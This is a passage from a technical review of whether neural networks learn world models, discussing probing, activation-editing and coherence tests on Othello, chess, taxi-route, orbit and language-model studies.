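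This happens mostly on routes unlike those in training. A typical training route starts 9 turns from its destination, while the pairs chosen for drawing the map were typically 32 turns apart. Beckmann and colleagues counted illegal turns in 8.5% of these rides and found that 81% reached the destination, so at least half of the failures were rides that ran out of moves. Removing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error. Detours cause the same problem because they keep pushing the taxi away from its destination, leaving it still far away late in a long ride.

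The paper's reanalysis of compression is the most direct challenge to Vafa and colleagues. In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activations after both routes. The network therefore represented the two routes as ending in the same place. Its predictions for the two routes disagreed later, during long continuations. When the researchers kept the same routes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although they could still read the right intersection from the activations almost every time.

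Compression therefore measures both whether a network merges equivalent histories and whether it can track its position over a long ride. This weakens the claim that the taxi network has an incoherent map, but the network still isn't coherent in the sense used here, because it behaves differently after two routes to the same corner. An inflationist can now cite a mostly correct map, though a deflationist can reply that the network uses it reliably only on familiar kinds of routes.

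Changing the training objective also seems to help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares several objectives on Manhattan taxi rides. The best compression score, 0.71, came from a transformer trained to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. Ordinary next-item prediction does little to penalize an inconsistent internal state as long as the next turn is right, so some incoherence may come from the training objective more than from the transformer architecture.

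The same may be true of the fixed number of layers, which prevents a transformer from feeding a finished state back into its next update. A chain of thought, in which the network writes out intermediate steps and reads them again, removes that obstacle. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adapts compression and distinction to neurons by measuring how far the sets of active neurons overlap after two histories:

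compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|,

where N and N′ are the two sets. Distinction is one minus the same ratio, applied to histories that lead to different states. On tasks that require tracking the state of an automaton, the paper concludes that transformers with a chain of thought do recover the automaton. A network that writes down its states has an easier job than Othello-GPT, which sees only moves.

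### Random games against championship games

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game network's compression score is impressive because a pair of openings can easily fail the test. The researchers simulated 1,000 random games to find different openings that reach the same board. Random games rarely share a board after the first ten moves or so, so the openings in the test are short, but the continuations run to the end of the game. For almost every pair, the network accepted the same moves throughout. A bag of heuristics tied to particular move orders would probably have failed more often.

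The contrast was equally clear in the detour test, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's move with another legal one. The table shows the percentage of games without an illegal move.

| Chance of replacing a move | Championship, random replacement | Championship, least likely move | Random games, random replacement | Random games, least likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
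| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

The championship network's perfect score without detours is misleading. If the network always plays its top move from the start of the game, it plays the same game every time, so the 100% may reflect a single game that it learned well. On real test games, its top move was illegal about 5% of the time. The detours may therefore have revealed mistakes that the network also makes in ordinary positions, rather than a particular difficulty with unexpected moves.

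The compression and distinction scores also put the championship network at a disadvantage. In random games all legal moves are equally likely, so their probabilities are well above the 1% threshold. But strong players hardly ever choose some legal moves, so a good model of their games should give those moves less than 1%. Such a model might even be right to predict different moves after two openings that reach the same position, because the order of moves can reveal something about the players. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids sensitive thresholds of this kind by testing models with adversarial sequences. Still, a threshold can't explain the illegal moves after detours, so the championship network does have a poorer grasp of the game.

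It isn't clear why the network trained on random games did better. Random games cover a much wider range of positions, and Vafa and colleagues emphasise that both the Othello and taxi networks did better with random data. But the random-game network also learned from far more games. The taxi networks differ in both coverage and amount of data too. However, adding traffic gave the second taxi network more than ten times as many shortest paths, and its compression score fell from 0.10 to 0.05. More data of the same narrow kind did not help, which suggests that coverage matters. Separating the two explanations for Othello would require training a network on about 112,000 random games, the size of the championship training set, and repeating the tests.

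Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the highest among the eight models was 0.53. The results illustrate that a model can solve a task without treating equivalent descriptions alike, but they are less useful as a guide to current systems because the models are from 2024 or earlier.

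### Planets: good predictions and a nonsensical law of gravity

A model might have one consistent world for predicting moves and still not use it for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 follow-up by Vafa and three co-authors, measures a network's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn when a small amount of data fits several rules. The researchers train the network further, or fine-tune it, on many small sets of made-up answers that depend only on the state of the world, then check whether its answers for new inputs also depend on the state.

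They first tried this on planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to continue lists of coordinates. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

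They also asked it for the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. After fine-tuning on the correct forces for 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the other forces badly. For a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to find the law implied by the network's answers. Five samples produced five different laws, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law each time.

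The orbits in this test reveal little about the force the network has to predict, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, and the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on that mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, but symbolic regression still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r). The lack of information about mass therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the network's failure.

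Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the network's data was encoded. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Each token started training as a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring intervals were initially no more related than those for distant ones. In the released network, a linear map from the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

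When Liu and colleagues instead supplied continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to make the network more robust, it learned to fit ellipses. Johannes Kepler had described orbits this way before Newton explained them with a force. To get representations of the force, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how many past positions the network could use. If the time steps are short enough, Newton's law determines the next position from the current and previous ones. A network given a long stretch of orbit can instead fit an ellipse to it and predict the next position without representing the force.

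The reply used simpler orbits than the original study, with a single planet and the same gravitational strength throughout, and it looked for the force in the network's activations rather than asking the network to use it in a new task. Still, it undermines any general conclusion that transformers can't learn forces from orbits. It also suggests that a network can learn more than surface statistics without learning Newton's law, which is what the researchers were testing for, because an ellipse with the sun at one focus is also a compact and accurate description of an orbit.

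*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network to test it corrupts the physics it had already represented, which is a reasonable worry about any test based on fine-tuning. The 2025 study's Othello experiments offer a partial check, because the researchers varied the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500. If fine-tuning destroyed the network's representation of the board, the scores should have been clearly better after 10 steps than after more. For the transformer, agreement on identical boards was somewhat higher after 10 steps, but separation of different boards was somewhat lower, and there was no clear trend overall.

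### Othello boards that allow the same moves

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and repeated this 100 times. Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's answer for the list of moves x, and φ(x) the board it leads to. They computed

- respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

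then rescaled both so that 0 corresponds to an uninformative network and 1 to a perfect one. They compared transformers with four other kinds of network that process a sequence step by step. The table also shows how well each network learned to tell whether black or white had more discs.

| Network | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, trained on games | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, trained on games | More discs, untrained | More discs, trained on games |
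|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

Learning Othello first did not help the transformer. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* concludes that these networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

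The scores for distinguishing boards are hard to interpret, though. A network that represents a board square by square will give similar answers for boards that differ in one or two squares. The test counts this sensible behavior as a failure, because its random labels treat all boards as unrelated. That may be why all five kinds of network scored higher before they had learned anything about the game. The test also used only openings of up to ten moves, and a network could tell many of these apart just from which squares the players had used.

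The scores for respecting boards are more informative, and the other four kinds of network did improve on them with training. The transformer's 0.70 is still surprisingly low given Othello-GPT's compression score of 0.98. The two networks differ in size, but both learned from 20 million random games. The activations may keep traces of the order of moves. These traces would not affect which moves the network accepts next, but fine-tuning on arbitrary labels could pick them up.

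On more natural tasks, however, training on games improved accuracy for every kind of network, both in counting discs and in answering two similar questions about where black's discs are. The transformer's error rate on the disc count fell from about 25% to 4%. This is evidence for transferability, although the network may be reusing features other than a complete representation of the board.

The researchers claim that their scores predict success on these tasks, because the ratio of respecting state to one minus distinguishing state correlates strongly with performance. They report only the sizes of the correlations, which are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for accuracy. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, these correlations have the same sizes but are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. Much of the correlation comes from an untrained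 RNN with an extreme ratio and poor accuracy. The correlations are therefore no evidence that the inductive bias scores measure how well a network can reuse what it knows about the board.

A more convincing result is that the fine-tuned networks confused different boards more often when the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and the other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. Even when it got squares wrong, the board it produced often had the same legal moves as the real one.

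Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so the network can often mistake one for another without getting the next turn wrong. In both cases, the network separates states most clearly where the difference affects its next prediction. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) found in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* that edits to Othello networks also become less effective as the rules get simpler.

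Othello-GPT still has more than a list of legal moves, since linear probes read more than 99% of the squares correctly. But a fact can be present in the activations without being prominent enough to guide learning from 100 examples. A deflationist could reasonably say that the model represents the board in order to predict the next move, and that a general model of the game would be equally available for any question about it.

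### Does the network represent the rules?

A consistent world includes rules for how states change, and Cao and colleagues looked for signs of these rules in Othello-GPT. They divided illegal moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without trapping any enemy discs, and making a move that only the other player could legally make.

The paper is inconsistent about how likely such moves become late in the game. The main text describes a probability of an illegal next move that reaches 7.1% at move 58. The appendix instead gives the formula

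1 − ∏ (1 − p_t),

where p_t is the probability of an illegal move at move t and the product runs over all moves so far. On that reading, 7.1% is the chance of an illegal move at any point up to then, and the risk at a single move is far smaller. This seems to fit better with the games that the network played against itself, of which 11.5% contained an illegal move.

The researchers also used a linear probe to sort moves into four classes, one for legal moves and one for each of the three kinds of illegal move. It was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The activation directions for the three kinds of illegal move also pointed away from each other. The network evidently processes these kinds of move differently, though this doesn't show that it checks moves against rules. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations along these directions would make the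 network play illegal moves.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations z after the sixth layer move from one position to the next,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖,

and compares this distance with its usual size at that stage of a legal game. Around an illegal move, the steps tend to be shorter than usual. The detector averages over four moves on either side to find where the change begins. Its AUROC was about 0.68, meaning that a random illegal move got a higher score than a random legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Applying it to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the original version caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones.

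Every legal move in Othello flips at least one disc, so the steps may be shorter for moves that trap nothing because the network has fewer changes to make to its board. That would explain why the detector worked best on these moves, with an AUROC of about 0.76, and much less well on moves to occupied squares, with 0.60. The detector could therefore succeed even if the network treats every move as legal.

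## Chess, and Othello with altered rules

It is still unclear whether the championship Othello network did worse than the random-game one because its games came from people or because there were too few of them. Chess helps separate these explanations because billions of human games are available online. Researchers can also change Othello's rules while keeping the network and the amount of data the same, to find out which features of a game lead a network to represent the board internally.

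### Chess from the moves alone

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained transformers on chess games in a notation that writes each move as a starting square followed by an ending square. This let them test for board tracking without examining activations. They gave the network the moves of a game and the starting square of the next move, then checked whether the ending square it predicted was legal.

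If the game so far is e2e4 e7e5 and the next move begins with f1, the legal destination squares are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. Since f1 doesn't appear in the earlier moves, the network has to have learned that White's bishop starts there and that moving the pawn from e2 opened a diagonal for it.

With enough training games, the networks completed moves legally with high accuracy. They did worse with few games, but information about the board during training helped. In a second test, the networks had to identify a square occupied by a given type of piece. This test is weaker evidence because the researchers had to add piece labels to the training data, and these labels reveal part of the board.

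In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) also examined the activations. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time in ordinary chess notation. A move such as "Nf3" gives the piece and its destination but usually not its starting square, so a reader needs to know the board position to tell which knight moved.

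The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Counting draws as half a win, the smaller scored 46% and the larger 64% against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't replaying stored games.

Karvonen then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece. The probes were right on 99.1% of squares for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger one, against about 75% for untrained networks. Karvonen labelled pieces as "mine" and "theirs", but used separate probes for White's and Black's turns. For each probe, "mine" always means the same colour, so the results can't show whether the network itself represents pieces as "mine" and "theirs", as Othello-GPT does.

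The probes were most accurate after the sixth layer of the smaller network, but the larger network needed 12 layers to reach similar accuracy. The larger network evidently doesn't finish computing the board state as early as it could. This would fit a network that improves its representation of the board a little in each layer, although the probes alone can't establish that.

### Deleting a piece

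To test whether the networks used this board, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the edit works, the network's next move should be legal on a board without that piece. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions, with five moves sampled in each.

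| Network | Altered board, no edit | Altered board, after edit | Real board, no edit | Real board, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 99.8 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 85.4 |

An edit that only made the network less likely to move the chosen piece would also raise the percentage on the altered board. The last column helps rule this out as the whole explanation. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the real board, compared with 8% on the altered one. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only if the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square.

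The edits were less precise than the best ones in Othello. Deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. Karvonen got about 98% legal moves by searching for a suitable edit strength in each position, but that search involved checking whether the resulting moves were legal.

As in Othello, the choice of layer mattered. Editing only the fifth layer of the smaller network gave 85.5% legal moves on the altered board. Editing only the first layer gave 7.7%, much worse than no edit, and editing only the last gave 42.5%, barely better than no edit.

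### Estimating the players' skill

In games between people, the players' skill helps to predict the next move. Karvonen trained linear probes to tell whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1,550 or above 2,050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one. Leaving out players between these ratings makes the task easier. A probe that estimated the rating itself was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

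Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, then used the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector" to add or subtract while the network played. Karvonen also had the networks play from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table gives their percentage scores against Stockfish's weakest level.

| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
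|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Adding the skill vector reverses about half of the fall from 69.6% to 16.7%, so the fall may not be due entirely to the fragility that deflationists warn about, in which a network plays well only in familiar positions. Karvonen suggests that the network predicts weak moves because 20 random moves look like those of weak players. The skill probe supports this, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill, though it could choose only between "low" and "high".

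Some of the fall therefore occurs because the network was trained to predict the players' next move, good or bad. The other half may still come from difficulty with unfamiliar positions. This is an example of the problem Grzankowski and colleagues raised about isolated failures.

### Do human games teach the rules?

Karvonen suspected that the championship Othello network did badly because it had too little data. The chess networks were trained on about 120 times as many human games, and they formed an internal representation of the board that probes could read and edits could change. Training on human games therefore doesn't by itself prevent a network from learning to represent the board.

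But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because chess boards may also be easier to track. A chess move usually changes two squares and never more than four, and the notation gives the square where the piece lands. An Othello transcript doesn't record which discs flip. Karvonen's tests also don't establish whether the chess networks are coherent, and the championship network did especially badly on the compression and distinction tests.

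Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, tested how well knowledge from human games carries over to random ones. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full state of the game after every move, including castling rights. The results indicate how much of the rules a network can learn from human games under favourable conditions. They are not evidence of what next-move prediction teaches, because the networks were given the correct board throughout training.

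The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every detail was right. All four types of network they compared, at about 18 million parameters, were correct at least 99.8% of the time on new human games. On random legal games of the same lengths, their accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 98.1%, and networks of about 40 million parameters scored 96.6% to 99.0%. Full random games are longer, and the best network's accuracy on them was only about 80%.

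Most of what the networks learned thus applies to positions people would never reach, but tests on human games alone would have missed the remaining errors. One type of network fell from 98.7% on the shorter random games to 61.2% on the full ones, so the length of a game can matter even more than how unusual its positions are. At the smaller sizes, the three types that carry a state forward from move to move did much better than the transformer, which has to reconstruct the board in a fixed number of layers.

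### One network, two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato asked what happens when one network has to learn two games. They trained networks of Othello-GPT's design on pairs of games, using 20 million random games of each and no label saying which game a list came from. They paired standard Othello with each of these variants:

- NoMidFlip, in which only the two end discs of a captured line flip
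- DelFlank, which starts with the discs spread out, allows a move next to any of the player's own discs, and removes captured discs instead of flipping them
- Iago, which is standard Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

The networks predicted moves almost perfectly in both games of each pair. To see whether they used the same board representation for both, the researchers fitted separate linear probes for each game and compared the probes' directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In most layers, the similarity to standard Othello was about 0.95 for NoMidFlip and about 0.67 for DelFlank.

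They then edited the network's representation of the board in one game using probe directions from the other. This steered the predictions nearly as well as the game's own probes did, even with DelFlank. A network can therefore use much the same board representation under different rules. This result is hard to explain if the network predicts each legal move from its own set of correlations with earlier moves. It is less of a problem for the heuristic account of how the network fills in the board. NoMidFlip and standard Othello treat captures of one or two discs identically, so many local rules would work in both.

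For Iago, the similarity was only 0.03, but a single rotation of each layer's probe directions raised it to 0.98. Such a rotation has so many dimensions to adjust that even random directions reach 0.68, still far below 0.98. The researchers also fed the network standard games, rotated its activations and got nearly perfect predictions for Iago. They conclude that the board representation doesn't depend on the names of the squares. But the network might have learned the same solution twice, in different directions, since a rotation can relate two representations even if different components compute them.

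Sharing a board creates a problem because the same opening can be legal in standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The researchers found that the directions for a square differed most where the two games were most likely to leave it in different states. The directions for "empty" were almost the same everywhere, because a square stays occupied in both games once someone has played there.

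They traced the choice between the games to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. On ambiguous openings, 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one game normally went to the standard game's moves. Steering the circuit raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction. Switching the circuit off reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it made moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundred times as likely.

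With DelFlank, the network doesn't seem to have maintained both boards. On longer move lists that were legal in both games, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. A second board would almost never have improved the network's predictions, because random play makes the two games diverge quickly. Of 20 million DelFlank training games, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello at move 10.

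### Simpler rules and less usable boards

Brodjian and colleagues trained a separate network on each of four versions of Othello, using the same design and amount of data for each. The first was the standard game. The second, "adjacent-flip", lets a player move next to any of their own discs. Captures still flip discs, but only 0.27 per move on average, compared with 2.2 in the standard game. "Adjacent-noflip" uses the same placement rule without flips, and "standard-noflip" removes flips from the standard game but keeps its placement rule.

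In standard-noflip, each square can hold only one colour. The four starting discs form a checkerboard, with colours alternating along rows and columns and matching along diagonals. A legal move places a disc next to an enemy disc with a friendly disc beyond it, which is possible only along a row or column. Every new disc therefore continues the checkerboard.

The researchers edited the colour of one disc after 20 moves and compared the network's new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. They measured success with

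edit index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new),

where d_old and d_new are the prediction's distances from the correct answers for the old and new boards, counting only squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. The index is −1 if the network still predicts for the old board and +1 if it predicts perfectly for the new one.

The researchers tried vector edits with a linear probe and gradient edits with a nonlinear one. They also trained an "inverse map", a small network that reverses a probe by estimating activations from a board, and wrote its output over the real activations after one layer. The table compares these methods. The first two columns give the share of errors that a linear probe removes relative to always guessing the most common state of each square.

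| Rules | Board read from the move list | Board read from the network | Vector edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent-flip | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent-noflip | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard-noflip | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Linear probes read the board well in all four games, but editing became less effective as the rules got simpler. The table also shows that when pieces don't flip, a linear probe can read the board just as well from the move list itself. High probe scores therefore mean little in that case, and the board representation doesn't count as a learned world model under the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

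The middle rows are less certain than the first and last, because the score of +0.35 and both of the less negative scores for adjacent-noflip varied a good deal between training runs. Adjacent-noflip was also editable in special cases. An inverse map fitted only to positions after move 20 reached +0.86 on those positions. It also worked after nearby even-numbered moves but failed after odd-numbered ones, when the other player was to move. The network seems to have usable information about colours, but in a form that depends on whose turn it is.

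In standard Othello, the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth layers. The researchers also blocked later layers from reading earlier positions in the move list. Blocking the last two layers increased the prediction loss by only 0.013, from about 2.03, while blocking the last four or more increased it by over 0.25. These results are good evidence for the two-stage account. By about the fifth layer, the network has collected nearly all the information it uses from the list, and the remaining layers compute the legal moves from that information.

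### Moving discs and the inverse map

Brodjian and colleagues built a second world, Rayworld, in which two discs move at constant speed across a flat space. The network receives only a row of 128 pixels, each showing what one ray from an observer hits, and has to predict the next row. Eight numbers describe the full state by giving the position and velocity of each disc.

A linear probe could recover these numbers fairly well, explaining 87% of their variation. But when the researchers tried to move a disc with probe-based edits, the edit index was only −0.10 for vector edits and −0.16 for gradient edits, compared with +0.59 for the inverse map. A vector edit could make the probe's output match the new position exactly while barely changing the predicted picture.

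The researchers conclude that the inverse map works by writing part of the next picture into the activations. When they applied the network's final step to the activations after each layer, a rough version of the next picture appeared by the third layer and most of it by the fifth. The inverse map also began to work at the third layer. If they are right, the map's success doesn't show that the network represents positions in a form that the probes missed, because a person can control the network by specifying positions even if it never represents positions as such.

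The edit also doesn't last. In one set of tests, the index fell from +0.61 to −0.63 one step later, because the transformer processes the earlier pictures again and they still show the disc on its old path. Edits lasted only when the researchers rewrote those pictures to match. A simulator would carry the changed state forward by itself, which is a stricter requirement than changing the next prediction.

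### What a predictor has to keep

To explain these differences, Brodjian and colleagues use the idea of a causal state, from a field called computational mechanics. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h, u) = P(future | h′, u) for every u,

where u stands for future inputs that the network doesn't have to predict, such as the direction of a camera. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. The full state of the game is always enough for such predictions, so the causal state can leave out some of its distinctions but never needs to add any.

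In standard-noflip, the possible future moves depend only on which squares are occupied and whose turn it is. The discs' colours add no further information about those moves, though a person describing the position would probably list them. A network can therefore predict equally well without a separate record of colours, and if it has no such record, trying to edit one should have no effect. In standard Othello, colours change often and affect which moves are legal, so few summaries simpler than the board would predict equally well.

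The account fits adjacent-noflip less well. Colours affect the legal moves there, so the causal state has to include them, but probe-based edits failed. A transformer can look back at the whole move list, and without flips the list gives each disc's colour almost directly, so the network may not need to collect all the colours into one board. What it has to keep at one position would then depend on how easily it can look up earlier moves, as well as on what its predictions require.

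One of the Rayworld experiments supports this. The researchers changed the observer's viewpoint with every picture and made the network fix its summary before receiving the next viewpoint, so the summary had to work for any viewpoint. In a version with eight rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for vector edits and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient edits. The improvement disappeared when the network had access to the whole history after receiving the viewpoint. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller, and the edits still fell short of the researchers' threshold for success.

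A failed edit is therefore weak evidence for the deflationist view that a network relies on surface statistics. All of these networks predicted almost as well as possible, and the standard-noflip network came closest among the Othello ones. Leaving out a distinction that never affects the future doesn't show a shallow grasp of the game. Good predictions and accurate probes are also not enough to support the inflationist conclusion that a network uses the state a person would write down.

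The order of the results also fits Millière and Buckner's observation that networks keep using shortcuts until the shortcuts stop working. The most usable board appeared in the game where shortcuts help least. If networks built models of the world whenever they could, the simplest games should have produced the most usable boards. This supports the deflationist's view of how networks learn, but it also explains why a network trained on standard Othello would end up with the board that the inflationist expected.

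Brodjian and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict the results of many possible actions would create the same pressure to represent the state. This remains a hypothesis for other systems, because they tested only one transformer design at one depth, and their worlds differ in difficulty as well as in what prediction requires.

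## Places, dates and changing situations in language models

To repeat the Othello experiments with language models, researchers pick a small part of the world where they know the answers, such as the contents of a chest in a story, the latitude of a city or the position of a robot. The facts that a probe is supposed to find in the model often appear explicitly in ordinary text, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with Othello.

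### Objects in stories and instructions

The earliest of these studies, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), predates Othello-GPT. It examined BART and T5, two language models trained on large collections of text. In one of its examples, a chest contains only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although no sentence states this, so a story in which someone then takes an apple out of it would make no sense.

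The researchers used two sources of text. Alchemy consists of about 3,900 human-written sequences of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. Each begins with a list of what the beakers contain. TextWorld is a text adventure game in which a program generates the rooms, the objects and the results of a player's actions. The researchers trained the models further to continue such texts, then trained probes to label statements about each object as true, false or unknown.

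The table gives the percentage of objects (or pairs of objects) for which the probe got every statement right. Where there are two numbers, the first is for BART and the second for T5.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ordinary text, then on these texts | 75.0 / 75.5 | 95.2 / 96.9 |
| Model trained on ordinary text only | 69.3 / 74.1 | 91.1 / 94.3 |
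| Model trained on these texts only | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Untrained model | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| No language model | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Probes can decode the situation in both TextWorld and Alchemy, but they do much better in TextWorld, where they close 74% to 83% of the gap between the best baseline and a perfect score, compared with about 30% in Alchemy. Most of the ability came from pretraining on ordinary text. Such pretraining had not generally helped models learn Othello, but TextWorld games are in English, so a model can use what it has learned elsewhere about chests and keys.

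Li, Nye and Andreas also report that editing the models' activations changed the generated text in predictable ways, which is evidence of causal use. The evidence for coherence is weaker, because the probe for T5 got the whole situation right for only 14% of Alchemy texts and 54% of TextWorld ones. Two sets of instructions that leave the beakers in the same state would probably often produce different probe readings.

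### The states of a program

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used a more controlled setting, closer to Othello. In the teaching language Karel, a program moves a robot around a grid with obstacles. The robot can step forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers. Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, and each pair showed the world before and after the program ran. The training text never included the grids in between.

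By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct. The researchers trained probes to read three facts after each command: the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting point, and whether it faced an obstacle. Averaged over the three facts, a linear probe scored 63% and a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers scored 82%.

The nonlinear probe might have done so much better because it computed the robot's position from a record of the commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes to read the states that would result if the commands had different meanings, for example if the command to turn left turned the robot right. If the activations held only a record of the commands, a probe should learn the altered meanings about as easily as the real ones. The probes for altered meanings were less accurate, so the activations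 seem to fit the real meanings better.

This control is clever, but some of the difference between the probes may come from the model's input, which includes grids showing where the robot should end up. Under the real meanings, a correct program takes the robot there, so a probe could use the destination to guess where the robot is, especially near the end. Under altered meanings the robot ends up somewhere else, so the destination helps less.

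The same point applies to a second finding, that probes could partly predict states two commands ahead, before the model had written those commands. The best probe scored 77.3%, slightly more than the 75.6% from knowing the current state exactly and assuming it stays the same.

The researchers call their control an intervention, but it changes the meanings that the probe has to learn, not the model's activations. It therefore supports the claim that the information can be decoded from the activations, but doesn't test whether the model uses it. The probes also improved along with the model's programs during the second half of training, but many things improve together during training.

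### Latitude, longitude and dates

The best-known study of this kind concerns facts that don't change during a text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. They also collected the names of historical figures, the titles of songs, films and books, and newspaper headlines, each with a date. They gave each name to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the activations at its last token. A linear probe then predicted the coordinates or the date, with weights W that minimise

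‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A contains the activations and Y the true values, and the second term discourages large weights.

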